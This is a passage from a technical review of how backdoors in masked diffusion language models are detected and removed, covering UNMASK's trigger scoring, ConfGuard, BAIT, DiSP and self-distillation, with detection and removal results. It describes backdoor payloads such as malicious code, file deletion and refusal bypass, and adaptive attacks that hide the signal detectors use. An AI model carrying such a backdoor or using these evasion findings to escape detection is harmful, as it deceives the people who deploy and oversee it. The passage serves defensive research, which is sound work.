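Many detectors depend on a left-to-right model's writing order. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConfGuard*, found that a backdoored left-to-right model produces its payload with unusually steady confidence. If 10% of 10,000 training examples contain the same payload, three passes over the data train the model on it 3,000 times, but on each clean answer only three times. Confidence also drops in ordinary answers wherever several next words are plausible. ConfGuard therefore raises an alarm when more than ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 0.99. On Llama 3.1, it caught 97% to 99% of triggered prompts, averaged over five attacks on each of three datasets, and flagged 2% to 8% of harmless ones.

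In masked diffusion, clean answers can also contain long runs of tokens predicted with high confidence. Wang and colleagues had to abandon the cutoff of ten because ordinary answers could reach it. The likely cause is the confidence-based remasking rule, which postpones uncertain words until their neighbours make them easier to predict. Most tokens therefore have a high probability by the time the sampler commits them, whether or not the prompt contains a trigger.

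With a new cutoff set on clean prompts, ConfGuard caught at most 7% of the prompts that triggered BadDLM's backdoors. On the refusal bypass in LLaDA, it did worse than chance, scoring a triggered prompt above a clean one only 15% of the time. The clean prompts in that test were harmful requests without the trigger, which the model usually refuses. Refusals use stock phrases, so they probably produced the longest runs of high-confidence tokens.

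Wang and colleagues adapted six other detectors. The table gives the lowest and highest share of triggered prompts that each caught across the eight BadDLM models, with the false-positive rate fixed at 5%.

| Detector | What it measures | Triggered prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | How improbable the prompt is according to GPT-2, a small older model | 10–28% |
| Masked likelihood | How improbable each prompt token is according to the model under test | 39–80% |
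| ONION | How much more natural the prompt becomes when one word is removed | 12–51% |
| IMBERT | How strongly each token affects the most confident predictions, using gradients | 1–27% |
| STRIP | Whether predictions stay confident when half the prompt changes | 0–7% |
| MDP | How much predictions shift when 30% of the prompt is masked | 2–49% |
| ConfGuard | The longest run of confident tokens in the answer | 0–7% |
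| UNMASK | Influence and independence of each prompt token | 95–100% |

STRIP relies on a trigger dominating the answer even when other words change. But it replaces half the words at random, so about half of its altered copies lose the trigger. Filters that flag improbable text do better because a trigger often seems out of place, though unusual names and technical terms often do too. The masked likelihood filter also averages over the whole prompt, so a single odd word among many ordinary ones has little effect on the score.

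UNMASK's designers adapted the older methods themselves, so a specialist in one of those methods might get better results from it. But tuning alone is unlikely to close gaps this wide.

### How UNMASK scores a prompt

UNMASK looks for a token that strongly affects the answer but has little connection to the rest of the prompt. For a prompt of *n* tokens, it prepares *n* + 2 versions: the original, *n* versions that each have a different token masked, and one with every prompt token masked. It then appends a fully masked answer of 128 positions to each. The network processes all the versions in one batch, and the sampler commits no tokens.

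The program first calculates each token's influence. It compares the predictions for the answer with and without the token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence at each answer position, and averages the five largest values:

$$\text{influence}_i=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j\in K_i}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(p_j\,\|\,p_j^{(-i)}\right)$$

Here $p_j$ is the prediction for answer position $j$ from the original prompt, $p_j^{(-i)}$ is the prediction when prompt token $i$ is masked, and $K_i$ is the set of five positions whose predictions change most. Averaging over all 128 positions would dilute the effect of a trigger that changes only a few words of the answer.

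Influence alone can't identify a trigger, because the answer should depend on the important words of a question. The program therefore also calculates how independent the token is of its context:

$$\text{independence}_i=\frac{m_i}{m_i+c_i}$$

$c_i$ is the probability the network assigns to the token when it can use the rest of the prompt, and $m_i$ is the probability it assigns when the whole prompt is masked. Both come from the runs already made.

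The formula applies Bayes' rule. Suppose a token is equally likely to belong to the sentence or to have been inserted without regard to the other words. Its probability is $c_i$ in the first case and $m_i$ in the second, so the chance that someone inserted it is $m_i/(m_i+c_i)$. This value is 0.5 when context makes no difference, and it approaches 0 as context makes the token more likely and 1 as context makes it less likely.

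A token's suspicion score is its influence multiplied by its independence, and a prompt's score is its highest token score. The following example uses invented values for a cake recipe request that contains an unrelated trigger word.

| | Trigger | Content word, "cake" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with context, *c* | 0.0001 | 0.2 |
| Probability without context, *m* | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Independence, *m*/(*m* + *c*) | 0.91 | 0.005 |
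| Influence | 4.4 | 2 |
| Score | 4.0 | 0.01 |

Masking "cake" changes the answer considerably, but the word scores almost zero because the rest of the request makes it easy to predict. The trigger scores 4.0, which becomes the score of the whole prompt. A misspelt name might be as independent of the rest of the request as the trigger is, but with an influence of 0.01 it would score only 0.009.

The program flags the prompt if its score exceeds a threshold, which the defender sets using only clean prompts. With 50 clean prompts and a target false-positive rate of 5%, the threshold is the third-highest clean score. Thresholds ranged from 0.018 to 1.348 in the 40 main tests, so each model needs its own. When the program flags a prompt, it also reports the position of the highest-scoring token, which is the suspected trigger.

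Wang and colleagues tested each factor separately. Influence alone caught only 5% of triggered prompts when BadDLM's payload in LLaDA was a brand name, probably because a brand name changes few words of the answer. Independence alone did better, but it caught only 66% on LLaDA models with ShadowMask backdoors, compared with 99% for the product of the two factors.

Taking *c* and *m* from a clean base model instead of the suspect one made almost no difference for BadDLM, but it lowered average detection for ShadowMask from 99% to 46%. ShadowMask uses the trigger as noise during training, which may change how the suspect model predicts that word in a way that would not show up in the clean model. A defender therefore doesn't need a trusted reference model for this check, and using one can make detection worse.

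### Why the first denoising step is the best place to look

During generation, as in training, a model that can see part of a payload can easily predict the rest without the trigger. If an answer already contains "delete every file under the home", most language models would continue with "directory". The trigger still caused the text, but masking the trigger at this point has little effect on the model's predictions.

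Wang and colleagues express this as a theorem. Let $P$ be the distribution of finished answers when the prompt contains a given token, and $Q$ the distribution when that token is masked. Let $P_t$ and $Q_t$ be the corresponding distributions of partly revealed answers with $t$ steps to go. The influence that remains, on average, is

$$\Delta_t=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_t\,\|\,Q_t)$$

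The first term is the token's total effect on the finished answer, which stays the same throughout. The second is the part of that effect already present in the visible words. When the answer is fully masked, it is identical for both prompts, so the second term is zero and all the influence remains. As more words appear, the second term never decreases, and the remaining influence reaches zero when the answer is finished.

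The theorem assumes that words appear according to the same masking process under both prompts. A real sampler does not guarantee this, because its choices depend on the model's confidence. The theorem also concerns whole answers, whereas UNMASK compares one position at a time. UNMASK can therefore miss some differences in the joint output, such as when a trigger changes which words occur together but not how often each occurs.

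Measurements on real denoising trajectories mostly agree with the theorem. In three backdoored LLaDA models, the trigger's influence peaked within the first eight of 128 steps for 99, 86 and 98 out of 100 prompts. By step 16, it had fallen to between 2% and 7% of its starting value. Detectors for image generators exploit a similar pattern. According to *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026), the earlier method NaviT2I detects trigger words by the unusually large changes they cause in a network's activity during the first stages of generation.

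### Detection results and running time

The 40 main tests covered the eight released BadDLM models and 32 ShadowMask models. For each model, Wang and colleagues used 100 triggered prompts and the same 100 prompts with the trigger removed, so a detector could not tell them apart by topic or other wording. At a 5% false-positive rate, UNMASK detected 99.3% of triggered prompts on average, compared with 54.8% for the best adapted baseline. Its lowest rate was 95%, for BadDLM's brand-name payload in Dream.

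UNMASK's highest-scoring token was the actual trigger more than 99% of the time on average, and at least 94% of the time in every group of tests. ONION, which also flags a suspect word, identified the trigger between 33% and 91% of the time. This accuracy matters because Wang and colleagues' method for removing a backdoor starts from the trigger that UNMASK identifies.

The check took between 0.09 and 0.95 seconds per prompt on one H200 GPU. Generating a 128-token answer in 128 steps took 5 to 63 times as long as the check when the GPU handled one request at a time, and 2 to 12 times as long when it handled eight together.

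These ratios would change greatly with long prompts or fast samplers. The check needs roughly one run of the network for every prompt token, while the answer needs one for every denoising step. For the coding prompts, which averaged 67 tokens, the check takes 69 runs and the answer takes 128, close to the measured ratio of about 2 on LLaDA with eight requests together. A prompt of 2,000 tokens would need 2,002 runs to check, about 16 times the computation of the answer. With a sampler that finishes in seven runs, checking the short coding prompts would take about ten times as much computation as answering them. An editing service that sends whole files to the model would need a version of the check that uses less computation.

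Longer prompts could also cause more false alarms, since the prompt's score is the maximum over all its tokens. Wang and colleagues tested this on 500 clean coding prompts of 24 to 128 tokens. The false-positive rate was 2.4% for the shortest prompts and between 3.9% and 7.0% for longer ones, with no steady rise. These prompts are too short to show whether false positives increase for documents or long conversations. The tests also used only 128-token answers, so they do not cover a payload that appears late in a long answer.

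### What happens when the attacker makes detection harder

Wang and colleagues retrained BadDLM backdoors in LLaDA in several ways that might weaken the signal. UNMASK still caught every triggered prompt when the trigger was a common word, including one found in 23% of ordinary coding requests. Training all the model's weights instead of a small added set lowered detection to 87% for one payload, but detection stayed at 98% or above for the other three.

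Multi-word triggers caused the largest drop in detection. UNMASK masks one token at a time, so the rest of the phrase stays in the prompt and may still activate the backdoor. Detection remained at 100% in 12 of 16 tests that included such triggers, but the lowest result was 61%. Masking short phrases as well as single tokens might help, but it would require more runs.

In the most demanding test, an adaptive attacker trained the model to hide the shift that UNMASK measures. The training hid the shift but cut the backdoor's success rate from 82% to 6%. This is encouraging because the trigger normally produces the payload by changing the first predictions. But the test covered only one payload, one model and one way of hiding the shift. An attacker trying to evade detection would try many more, and the example of two positions whose words change only in combination shows that a trigger can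 change the finished answer without changing the first predictions.

The tests also leave out triggers that are not words. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested ConfGuard on backdoors in left-to-right models that respond to a sentence structure or to a biblical or poetic style. Masking a single token barely changes a prompt's style, so UNMASK would probably give such a trigger a low influence score.

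### Why most flags will be false alarms

If 100 of a million prompts contain a trigger, UNMASK would catch about 99 of them and, at a 5% false-positive rate, also flag about 50,000 harmless prompts. Even with near-perfect detection, only about one flag in 500 would be correct, as estimated earlier.

In general, if a share $b$ of prompts contains a trigger, the detector catches a share $d$ of those, and its false-positive rate is $f$, then

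$$\text{share of flags that are correct}=\frac{d\,b}{d\,b+f(1-b)}$$

When triggers are rare, the false-positive rate matters far more than the detection rate. In the example, raising detection from 99% to 100% would find one more triggered prompt, while lowering the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% would avoid flagging 40,000 harmless ones. The table uses a fixed detection rate of 99%, although a stricter threshold would normally miss more triggers.

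| False-positive rate | Harmless prompts flagged per million | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 2 |

Each published test used only 100 clean prompts, too few to measure how UNMASK performs in the lower rows. A provider that wants a false-positive rate of 0.1% needs at least 1,000 clean prompts to set the threshold, and many more to check it. Small calibration sets also make the threshold imprecise. On models without a backdoor, thresholds set with 50 prompts for a 5% target produced false-positive rates of 5.2% to 7.6%. Some excess is expected because the procedure sets the threshold at the third-highest of the 50 scores, and a new clean prompt has a 3 in 51 chance, or 5.9%, of scoring above that.

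Flags can be more useful if the provider tests the suspected trigger instead of blocking the prompt outright. If the flagged word activates a backdoor, inserting it into several unrelated clean prompts should often produce the same strange output. Testing each distinct word once would be enough to dismiss many false alarms. The test should include prompts on the same subject as the original, because BadDLM's brand-name backdoor worked only on certain topics. The model could also answer the prompt without the flagged word, but this would spoil the answer whenever the word was an important name.

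A flagged prompt also does not prove that the model is backdoored. The threshold is set so that about 5% of clean prompts exceed it, so some prompts to a clean model will be flagged too. Only a confirmed trigger can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one.

### Finding a backdoor before the trigger arrives

Before deployment, the defender has a model and some clean prompts but no triggered ones. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) points out that finding a trigger through ordinary testing would require guessing it. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are 16 billion possible two-token triggers.

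Researchers who study image classifiers usually solve this by trigger inversion, in which they start with an arbitrary pattern and use the model's gradients to adjust it until it reliably produces a wrong label. This is much harder with text, because a word cannot change by a small amount. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) identifies a further difficulty in tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. A search for words that push the model towards "positive" will find "magnificent", which has that effect in a clean model too.

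#### Searching for the payload in left-to-right models

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the payload instead of the trigger. A left-to-right model learns to predict each payload word from the words before it as well as from the trigger. If a tester supplies the first word of the payload, the model therefore tends to produce the rest without the trigger.

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the answer to 20 clean prompts. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that most first tokens lead to different continuations for different prompts, while the first token of a payload leads to the same text every time. BAIT averages the probabilities of the tokens in that shared continuation and flags the model as backdoored if the average is above 0.9. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence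 (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) uses the same cutoff.

The search can go wrong in the first few words of the payload. In one backdoored model, the payload began "We have kidnapped", but across 20 clean prompts the average probability of "are" after "We" was 0.26, compared with 0.17 for "have". BAIT handles uncertain cases by looking one word further ahead. The next payload word after "We have" had a probability of 0.99, while the best continuation of "We are" had only 0.17, so the search chose "have".

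Shen and colleagues evaluated BAIT on 153 models. In the main comparison, a backdoored model scored higher than a clean one 98% of the time on average, compared with 61% for five methods that search for the trigger and payload together. Scans averaged about 13 minutes for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and took up to 95 minutes for larger ones. An attacker could push a backdoored model's score just below 0.9, but only by altering 40% of the training data, which reduced the model's performance on clean prompts by a third.

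BAIT works best when the payload is fixed text. Two of BadDLM's four payloads, a hostile tone and compliance with harmful requests, have no fixed wording, so a search for one repeated sequence would probably miss them in any kind of model.

#### Searching for a shift in image diffusion

For image diffusion, the first solution came from An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2024. The trigger in these models is a pattern that the attacker adds to the starting noise. For the backdoor to work, the pattern must shift the model's output at every step until the payload image appears. Elijah searches for a pattern $\tau$ that causes such a shift:

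$$\tau^{*}=\arg\min_{\tau}\ \big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}[M(\epsilon+\tau)]-\lambda\tau\,\big\|$$

Here, $\epsilon$ is random noise, $M$ is the network's prediction at the first step, and $\lambda$ sets how much of the pattern should persist in the output. The average prediction for ordinary noise is zero, so an output that moves in proportion to $\tau$ suggests a trigger. Elijah then generates a batch of images from noise containing the recovered pattern. If the images are nearly identical and not just noise, the model probably has a backdoor.

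An and colleagues tested 151 clean and 296 backdoored models and reported detection accuracy close to 100%. The search needs no real images and no example of the trigger, but it must be able to adjust the pattern gradually.

#### What is available for diffusion text

No comparable scanner for masked diffusion language models appears to have been published. In May, Cao and colleagues wrote that defences specific to these models were not yet established, and called for methods that detect abnormal trigger states or audit the denoising trajectory. UNMASK meets this need only partly, because it requires a triggered prompt. The earlier defence by Wan and colleagues, for models that handle images, needs no clean dataset, but it rewrites the poisoned training data, which someone who downloads only the weights does not have.

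BAIT's central idea might transfer to diffusion language models. Random masking trains the model to predict payload words from each other, so it should be able to do this even without the trigger. A tester could place a candidate word in an otherwise blank answer and check whether the same text forms around it for every prompt. If the payload can appear anywhere in the answer, the tester would have to vary the word's position too. BadDLM and ShadowMask change the masking that would create these links between payload words, so the strength of the links is uncertain.

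A simpler method is to try every possible one-word trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a sweep that appends each token to three clean prompts and ranks the tokens by how differently the suspect model and its base model predict the first word of the answer. A masked diffusion model predicts every answer position in one run, so the same sweep could reveal a payload that begins after the first word.

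At the speed of UNMASK's runs on LLaDA, sweeping 128,000 tokens over three short prompts would take about three to four hours for the two models together. Backdoors with a strong effect should stand out, such as ShadowMask, whose median trigger score in UNMASK's tests was between 2.4 and 3.6. The median was only 0.08 for BadDLM's brand-name payload in LLaDA, so a sweep could easily miss it, especially if none of the three prompts was on the right topic.

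A high rank in such a sweep would still need confirmation. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* also examined control models trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but without the backdoor. A method that ranks tokens by changes in the weights ranked the trigger high in several of these controls too. The ranking showed that fine-tuning had taught the model to respond to the word, but not that the word activated anything harmful.

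There are too many possible multi-word triggers to test each one, but testing parts of them may be enough. *TokenScanner* (2026) scanned the full vocabulary in small add-ons for image generators and found that most fragments of a trigger, and words close to it in meaning or form, could also activate the backdoor. If the same is true of diffusion text models, testing single words would also catch some longer triggers.

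Another approach tries to extract the poisoned training examples from the model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, report that backdoored left-to-right models tend to memorise those examples, so sampling text from the model can expose the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional series. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have activated it. A trigger defined by tone is a hard case because there is no fixed phrase to memorise, and a one-word trigger might surface more often.

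A deployer can therefore run a one-word sweep on a downloaded diffusion model with modest compute, if the base model is available for comparison. A suspicious word that reproduces a payload is good evidence of a backdoor. Finding nothing mainly makes a one-word trigger with a strong, immediate effect less likely, so the deployer would still need to check prompts during use.

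## Removing a backdoor and checking that it is gone

Published tests suggest that further training removes a backdoor when the examples pair the trigger with a normal answer, but mostly fails when the examples lack the trigger. A deployer therefore needs either the trigger itself or data that contains it.

### Cheap measures that mostly fail

The most obvious remedy is to train the model further on clean data. Zhai and colleagues trained BadDLM models this way for 15 epochs, three times as long as it took to plant the backdoors. They tested two datasets separately: Dolly-15k, a general set of instructions, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. Attack success fell only slightly in both tests, and stayed well above the 64% to 76% that the strongest rival attack achieved before any clean training.

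Cao and colleagues describe a similar test of ShadowMask, with up to 75,000 further training steps on clean text. A harsher version uses the trigger as noise in the clean text, so the model must learn to turn it back into ordinary words. They give no success rates for either version and conclude only that ShadowMask outlasts plain data poisoning.

Ordinary clean training probably fails to remove a backdoor because its examples do not contain the trigger. The loss never penalises the payload, so it provides little gradient to change the weights that link the trigger to the payload.

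A provider can also alter the prompts instead of the weights. Cao and colleagues had another language model paraphrase each prompt before a backdoored LLaDA answered it. Attack success fell only from 100% to 94.9%, while the share of acceptable answers to ordinary questions fell from 82.8% to 66.4%. The trigger was an emoji, which must have remained in most of the paraphrased prompts. Paraphrasing might more often remove a trigger word that has common synonyms.

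Dropping a small share of the prompt's tokens at random usually leaves a short trigger in place. Deleting 5% of the tokens removes a one-token trigger only 5% of the time, and deleting 20% would still leave it in four prompts out of five. In Cao and colleagues' tests, attack success mostly stayed above 90% when they dropped less than 10% of the tokens. When they dropped 10% or more, fewer than 70% of a clean model's answers and fewer than 60% of the backdoored model's answers were acceptable.

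Using fewer denoising steps does not help either, since ShadowMask works as well with 32 steps as with 1,024.

BEEAR, a more elaborate removal method for left-to-right models, searches for a shift in the model's internal activity that produces the unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave normally despite that shift. Zhai and colleagues applied it to BadDLM and told the defender which behaviour to look for, which a real defender might not know. The table gives attack success rates on LLaDA in per cent, with the range of MMLU scores in the last row.

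| Payload | Before | 3 epochs | 9 epochs | 15 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand name | 91.2 | 86.1 | 84.3 | 66.9 |
| Hostile tone | 94.5 | 90.9 | 85.2 | 61.4 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 91.8 | 86.2 | 83.8 | 69.6 |
| Malicious code | 94.8 | 84.5 | 80.6 | 57.6 |
| MMLU score | 65.3–65.4 | 65.1–65.3 | 64.6–65.0 | 54.9–57.8 |

After nine epochs, the backdoors still worked more than 80% of the time. Fifteen epochs weakened them further, but the model still produced malicious code in more than half of triggered answers, and its MMLU score fell by 8 to 10 points.

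### DiSP: relabelling the training data

Wan and colleagues designed DiSP, or Diffusion Self-Purification, for a deployer who has the suspect training data but does not know which examples are poisoned. It works because masked diffusion models can handle blanks in their input. When the right parts of an image containing the trigger are blank, the compromised model answers as if the trigger were absent, so it can write clean answers for its own training data.

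The program starts by estimating how strongly each image token affects the answer. With the answer fully masked, it calculates a score for image token *i*:

$$s_i=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta e_i^{\top}J_i^{\top}F\,J_i\,\Delta e_i$$

$\Delta e_i$ is the difference between the token's internal vector and that of the mask token. $J_i$ describes how the model's raw scores for answer words respond to a change in the token's vector, and $F$ converts those responses into a change in probabilities. The result approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence that masking the token would cause at the first denoising step. UNMASK measures a similar influence by rerunning the network for every prompt token, whereas DiSP estimates it for all image tokens at once from a few gradient calculations.

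The program then masks the highest-scoring 30% of tokens for LLaDA-V and 50% for LaViDa. These tokens stay masked while the compromised model writes a new answer, which replaces the old one in the training set. The program does this for every example, clean or poisoned. Finally, it fine-tunes the compromised model on the relabelled data, usually for a tenth as many epochs as Wan and colleagues used to plant the backdoor.

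The table gives the percentage of triggered images that still activated the backdoor. Pruning deletes the 30% of weights closest to zero. To test perfect filtering, Wan and colleagues deleted every poisoned example and retrained on the rest. No real filter could guarantee removing every poisoned example.

| Model and payload | No defence | Pruning | Perfect filtering | DiSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
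| LLaDA-V, refusal | 98.5 | 82.0 | 95.0 | 1.0 |
| LLaDA-V, inserted text | 92.5 | 15.0 | 74.5 | 0.5 |
| LLaDA-V, dog described as a boat | 94.5 | 39.0 | 78.5 | 0.5 |
| LaViDa, refusal | 93.5 | 90.0 | 59.5 | 1.5 |
| LaViDa, inserted text | 93.5 | 83.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LaViDa, dog described as a boat | 90.0 | 92.0 | 26.0 | 1.0 |

The results for perfect filtering are the best evidence for the rule about triggers in training data. Removing every poisoned example left a working backdoor in five of the six cases. In the sixth, LaViDa's inserted text, training on clean examples alone removed the backdoor completely, so clean training can succeed but a deployer cannot rely on it. DiSP instead keeps the poisoned examples and gives them normal answers, so the model learns to ignore the trigger.

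DiSP has to mask the right tokens to work. When Wan and colleagues skipped the masking or chose the tokens at random, the backdoors still worked at least 88% of the time, presumably because the model also wrote the payload into the new answers. When the tokens were chosen by their scores, DiSP also worked against a patch of visual noise, patches in all four corners, and a faint second image blended over the whole picture. Against the backdoor that made LLaDA-V insert text, it kept the attack's success rate below 3% at every poisoning rate from 10% to 50%.

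DiSP had little effect on ordinary performance, lowering LLaDA-V's average over six benchmarks by at most 0.12 points. However, LLaDA-V had written most of the answers in the poisoned datasets, so relabelling replaced one set of model-written answers with another. Relabelling expert-written answers could reduce performance more.

These tests covered only image triggers that an attacker plants by altering the data. BadDLM and ShadowMask use text triggers and also alter the masking. DiSP would be harder to apply to text, since masking 30% of a short question could remove the information needed to answer it.

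A deployer with suspect text data could also run UNMASK on the training prompts. The poisoned examples contain the trigger, so this might reveal it before any attacker uses it. If 400 of 4,000 prompts contain the same trigger word, that word should appear repeatedly among those UNMASK flags. At UNMASK's measured speeds, checking 4,000 prompts would take between 6 minutes and about an hour. This has not been tested on a training set in published work, but if it works, it would supply the trigger that the next method needs.

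### Self-distillation from a known trigger

Wang and colleagues remove a backdoor using only the checkpoint, the suspected trigger that UNMASK has located, and a few hundred clean prompts. They make two copies of the compromised model. The copy called the teacher stays fixed and sees each prompt without the trigger. The copy called the student sees the prompt both with and without the trigger, and learns to match the teacher's predictions in both cases:

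$$\text{loss}=\underbrace{\sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T_j(x)\,\|\,S_j(x^{+})\big)}_{\text{removal}}+\underbrace{\sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T_j(x)\,\|\,S_j(x)\big)}_{\text{preservation}}$$

Here $x$ is a clean prompt and $x^{+}$ is the same prompt with the trigger inserted. $T_j$ and $S_j$ are the teacher's and student's predictions for answer position $j$ when the whole answer is masked.

The removal term is large when the trigger changes the student's predictions. Suppose that at some position the teacher gives an ordinary word a probability of 0.9 and a payload word 0.1, and the trigger reverses these values in the student. That position adds about 1.76 to the loss. This amount shrinks to zero as the student learns to make the same predictions with the trigger as the teacher does without it.

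The preservation term applies to prompts without the trigger. It starts at zero, because the two copies are initially identical, and grows if the student's ordinary predictions drift. Without this term, the student could learn to ignore the trigger while its other answers got worse.

Wang and colleagues trained for 600 steps on 512 prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions. The prompts needed no answers because the teacher supplied the targets. Training changed only a small set of added weights and did not require a trusted reference model.

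The table shows results for LLaDA and Dream. Success is the percentage of triggered prompts that produced the payload, and quality is another language model's average rating, from 1 to 5, of answers to clean prompts.

| Backdoor | LLaDA success | LLaDA quality | Dream success | Dream quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDLM, malicious code | 100 → 0 | 2.84 → 2.76 | 97 → 0 | 3.44 → 3.49 |
| BadDLM, compliance with harmful requests | 89 → 5 | 3.88 → 4.14 | 87 → 4 | 3.46 → 3.39 |
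| BadDLM, hostile tone | 88 → 0 | 3.98 → 3.90 | 99 → 0 | 3.65 → 3.65 |
| BadDLM, brand name | 96 → 0 | 3.37 → 3.40 | 92 → 1 | 3.76 → 3.38 |
| ShadowMask, average of eight | 99 → 0 | 4.20 → 4.25 | 99 → 0 | 3.87 → 3.93 |

ShadowMask's success rate also fell to 0% on MMaDA and the small LLaDA2.0. Across all twelve groups of tests, the average success rate fell from 95% to 1%, a far better result than any of the less resource-intensive measures achieved.

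The average quality rating barely changed, from 3.57 to 3.56, but individual results varied more. Dream's rating fell by 0.38 points after the brand-name backdoor was removed. With 100 prompts per BadDLM test, it is hard to tell how much of such a change is due to chance. The ratings also measure general answer quality, so a deployer should rerun benchmarks for mathematics, coding or other skills the service needs.

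LLaDA's rating on clean prompts rose by 0.26 points after the removal of the refusal bypass, but those prompts appear to be harmful requests without the trigger. The gain may therefore reflect a change in how the model refuses, and it is weak evidence of how well the model helps with ordinary questions.

Some of the 4% to 5% success that remained for the refusal bypass is probably ordinary failure to refuse rather than an effect of the backdoor, because the compromised models already complied with some of the same requests when the trigger was absent. Comparing the repaired models with and without the trigger would show how much, but Wang and colleagues report only the rate with it.

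### What self-distillation takes for granted

The method depends mainly on the compromised model behaving well when the trigger is absent, because the student copies whatever that model does. This mostly held in the tests, where payloads other than the refusal bypass rarely appeared without the trigger.

If a payload sometimes leaks into ordinary answers, the student learns to reproduce the leak. An attacker could exploit this by making the payload appear in, say, 2% of answers without the trigger. Self-distillation would then tend to leave every user with a 2% risk of getting the payload in an answer, although the leak would also make the backdoor easier to notice. Self-distillation also preserves general flaws, such as refusals that fine-tuning has weakened for all prompts.

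A deployer should therefore test the compromised model without the trigger before using it as a teacher. If an untouched version is available, running both on the same prompts would show whether the compromised one has other faults.

Self-distillation also needs the complete trigger. UNMASK returns only one token, but a backdoor's trigger may be a phrase of two or three words. If the deployer inserts only one of those words during training, the backdoor may not activate, and the removal term will then have almost nothing to correct. Wang and colleagues tested detection of multi-word triggers but not removal. If the suspected trigger does not produce the payload in other prompts, the deployer should add neighbouring words from the flagged prompt before training.

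Self-distillation trains the model only on the first denoising step, when the whole answer is masked. Yamabe and Sakuma found that safety training from this state gave little protection once an attacker had planted part of a harmful answer. A repaired model might have the same weakness and still complete a malicious command if an infilling request contains the first half. Wang and colleagues did not test this, so a provider of code completion should test it.

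DiSP similarly assumes that the compromised model behaves well when the most influential image tokens are masked. Masking too many tokens can break this assumption. In Wan and colleagues' refusal test, masking about 75% of the image tokens slightly increased refusals, probably because too little of the picture remained for the model to answer. Relabelling at that masking level would train the model to refuse ordinary requests.

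### Choosing a remedy

The right choice depends mostly on what the deployer has.

| What the deployer has | What to try | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted earlier version of the model | Return to it and repeat the fine-tuning with trusted code and checked data | The check may miss poisoned examples |
| The suspect data and a compromised model that reads images | DiSP | No published results for text triggers or altered masking |
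| A checkpoint and a confirmed trigger | Self-distillation | Other triggers may remain |
| Only a checkpoint, with no known trigger | Replace it, or search for a trigger and check prompts during use | Clean training and prompt changes are unreliable |

Returning to an earlier version of the model is the safest option when one exists. BadDLM's attacker starts from a public model, so the deployer can go back to that model and lose only the specialist training. This can be even simpler when the fine-tuning comes as an adapter, a separate file of added weights that works alongside the original model. The eight BadDLM backdoors that Zhai and colleagues released are adapters. Running the original model without the adapter removes both the backdoor and any useful skills the adapter added.

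This does not work if the original model is compromised, which could happen with ShadowMask because an attacker can plant it during pretraining. The deployer then needs a model from another source or has to rely on removal.

Self-distillation is the best available repair for a text model once the deployer has confirmed a trigger. It needs little data and its published results are strong. But 36 of the 40 models in the main tests had word triggers, and all 40 had backdoors that the researchers had planted and could check. An organisation that finds a trigger in a downloaded model doesn't know how many others the attacker planted.

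Customers of a hosted service can't apply any of these remedies, but one who finds a trigger can help by sending the provider the full prompt and the output. The provider needs both to confirm the trigger and remove it.

### Whether removing one backdoor removes others

Each of Wang and colleagues' test models contained one planted backdoor, so their results cannot show whether a second one would survive the repair. The loss would not target a second backdoor directly, because neither the student nor the teacher would receive its trigger as input.

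Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied this problem in left-to-right models. They aimed to plant eight backdoors in each of six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. The payloads switched the language to French or German, made the text positive or negative, changed it to capitals or lower case, or produced one of two fixed sentences.

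To remove one backdoor, they inserted its trigger into 1% of a set of ordinary texts and kept the normal continuation. They trained the model on this set for 20 steps, which would include only about 200 examples with the trigger, and then tested all the other backdoors. Control training on similar text without any trigger left every backdoor working.

Removing one backdoor often suppressed others. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that changed capitalisation also disabled the French one. The larger Gaperon model had learned its French and German backdoors during pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the lower-case one later. Removing the lower-case backdoor also weakened the two learned in pretraining.

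These results suggest a possible way to remove unknown backdoors. A defender could plant a harmless backdoor in a suspect model and then remove it, in the hope that this also removes any backdoor an attacker planted. Bouger and colleagues compare this to vaccination.

However, the two fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of the others, with success rates near 100%. This is a serious gap because many payloads in the diffusion attacks are also fixed text, including ShadowMask's file-deletion command. A behaviour such as a hostile tone may be easier to remove indirectly than a command that deletes files.

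Another limitation is that all eight triggers were short runs of unusual words, so the models may have learned to ignore that general pattern. An attacker might avoid this effect by using a common word, a writing style or a different position in the prompt. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and leave other kinds of trigger to later work.

They also looked for a measurable sign that removal would spread. For each attention head and each of the other processing units in the network, they recorded how much its activity on triggered prompts changed during a removal. They then compared the changes from removing backdoor $a$ with those from removing backdoor $b$:

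$$\text{distance}=\sum_{\ell}\left|\bar d_a^{(\ell)}-\bar d_b^{(\ell)}\right|$$

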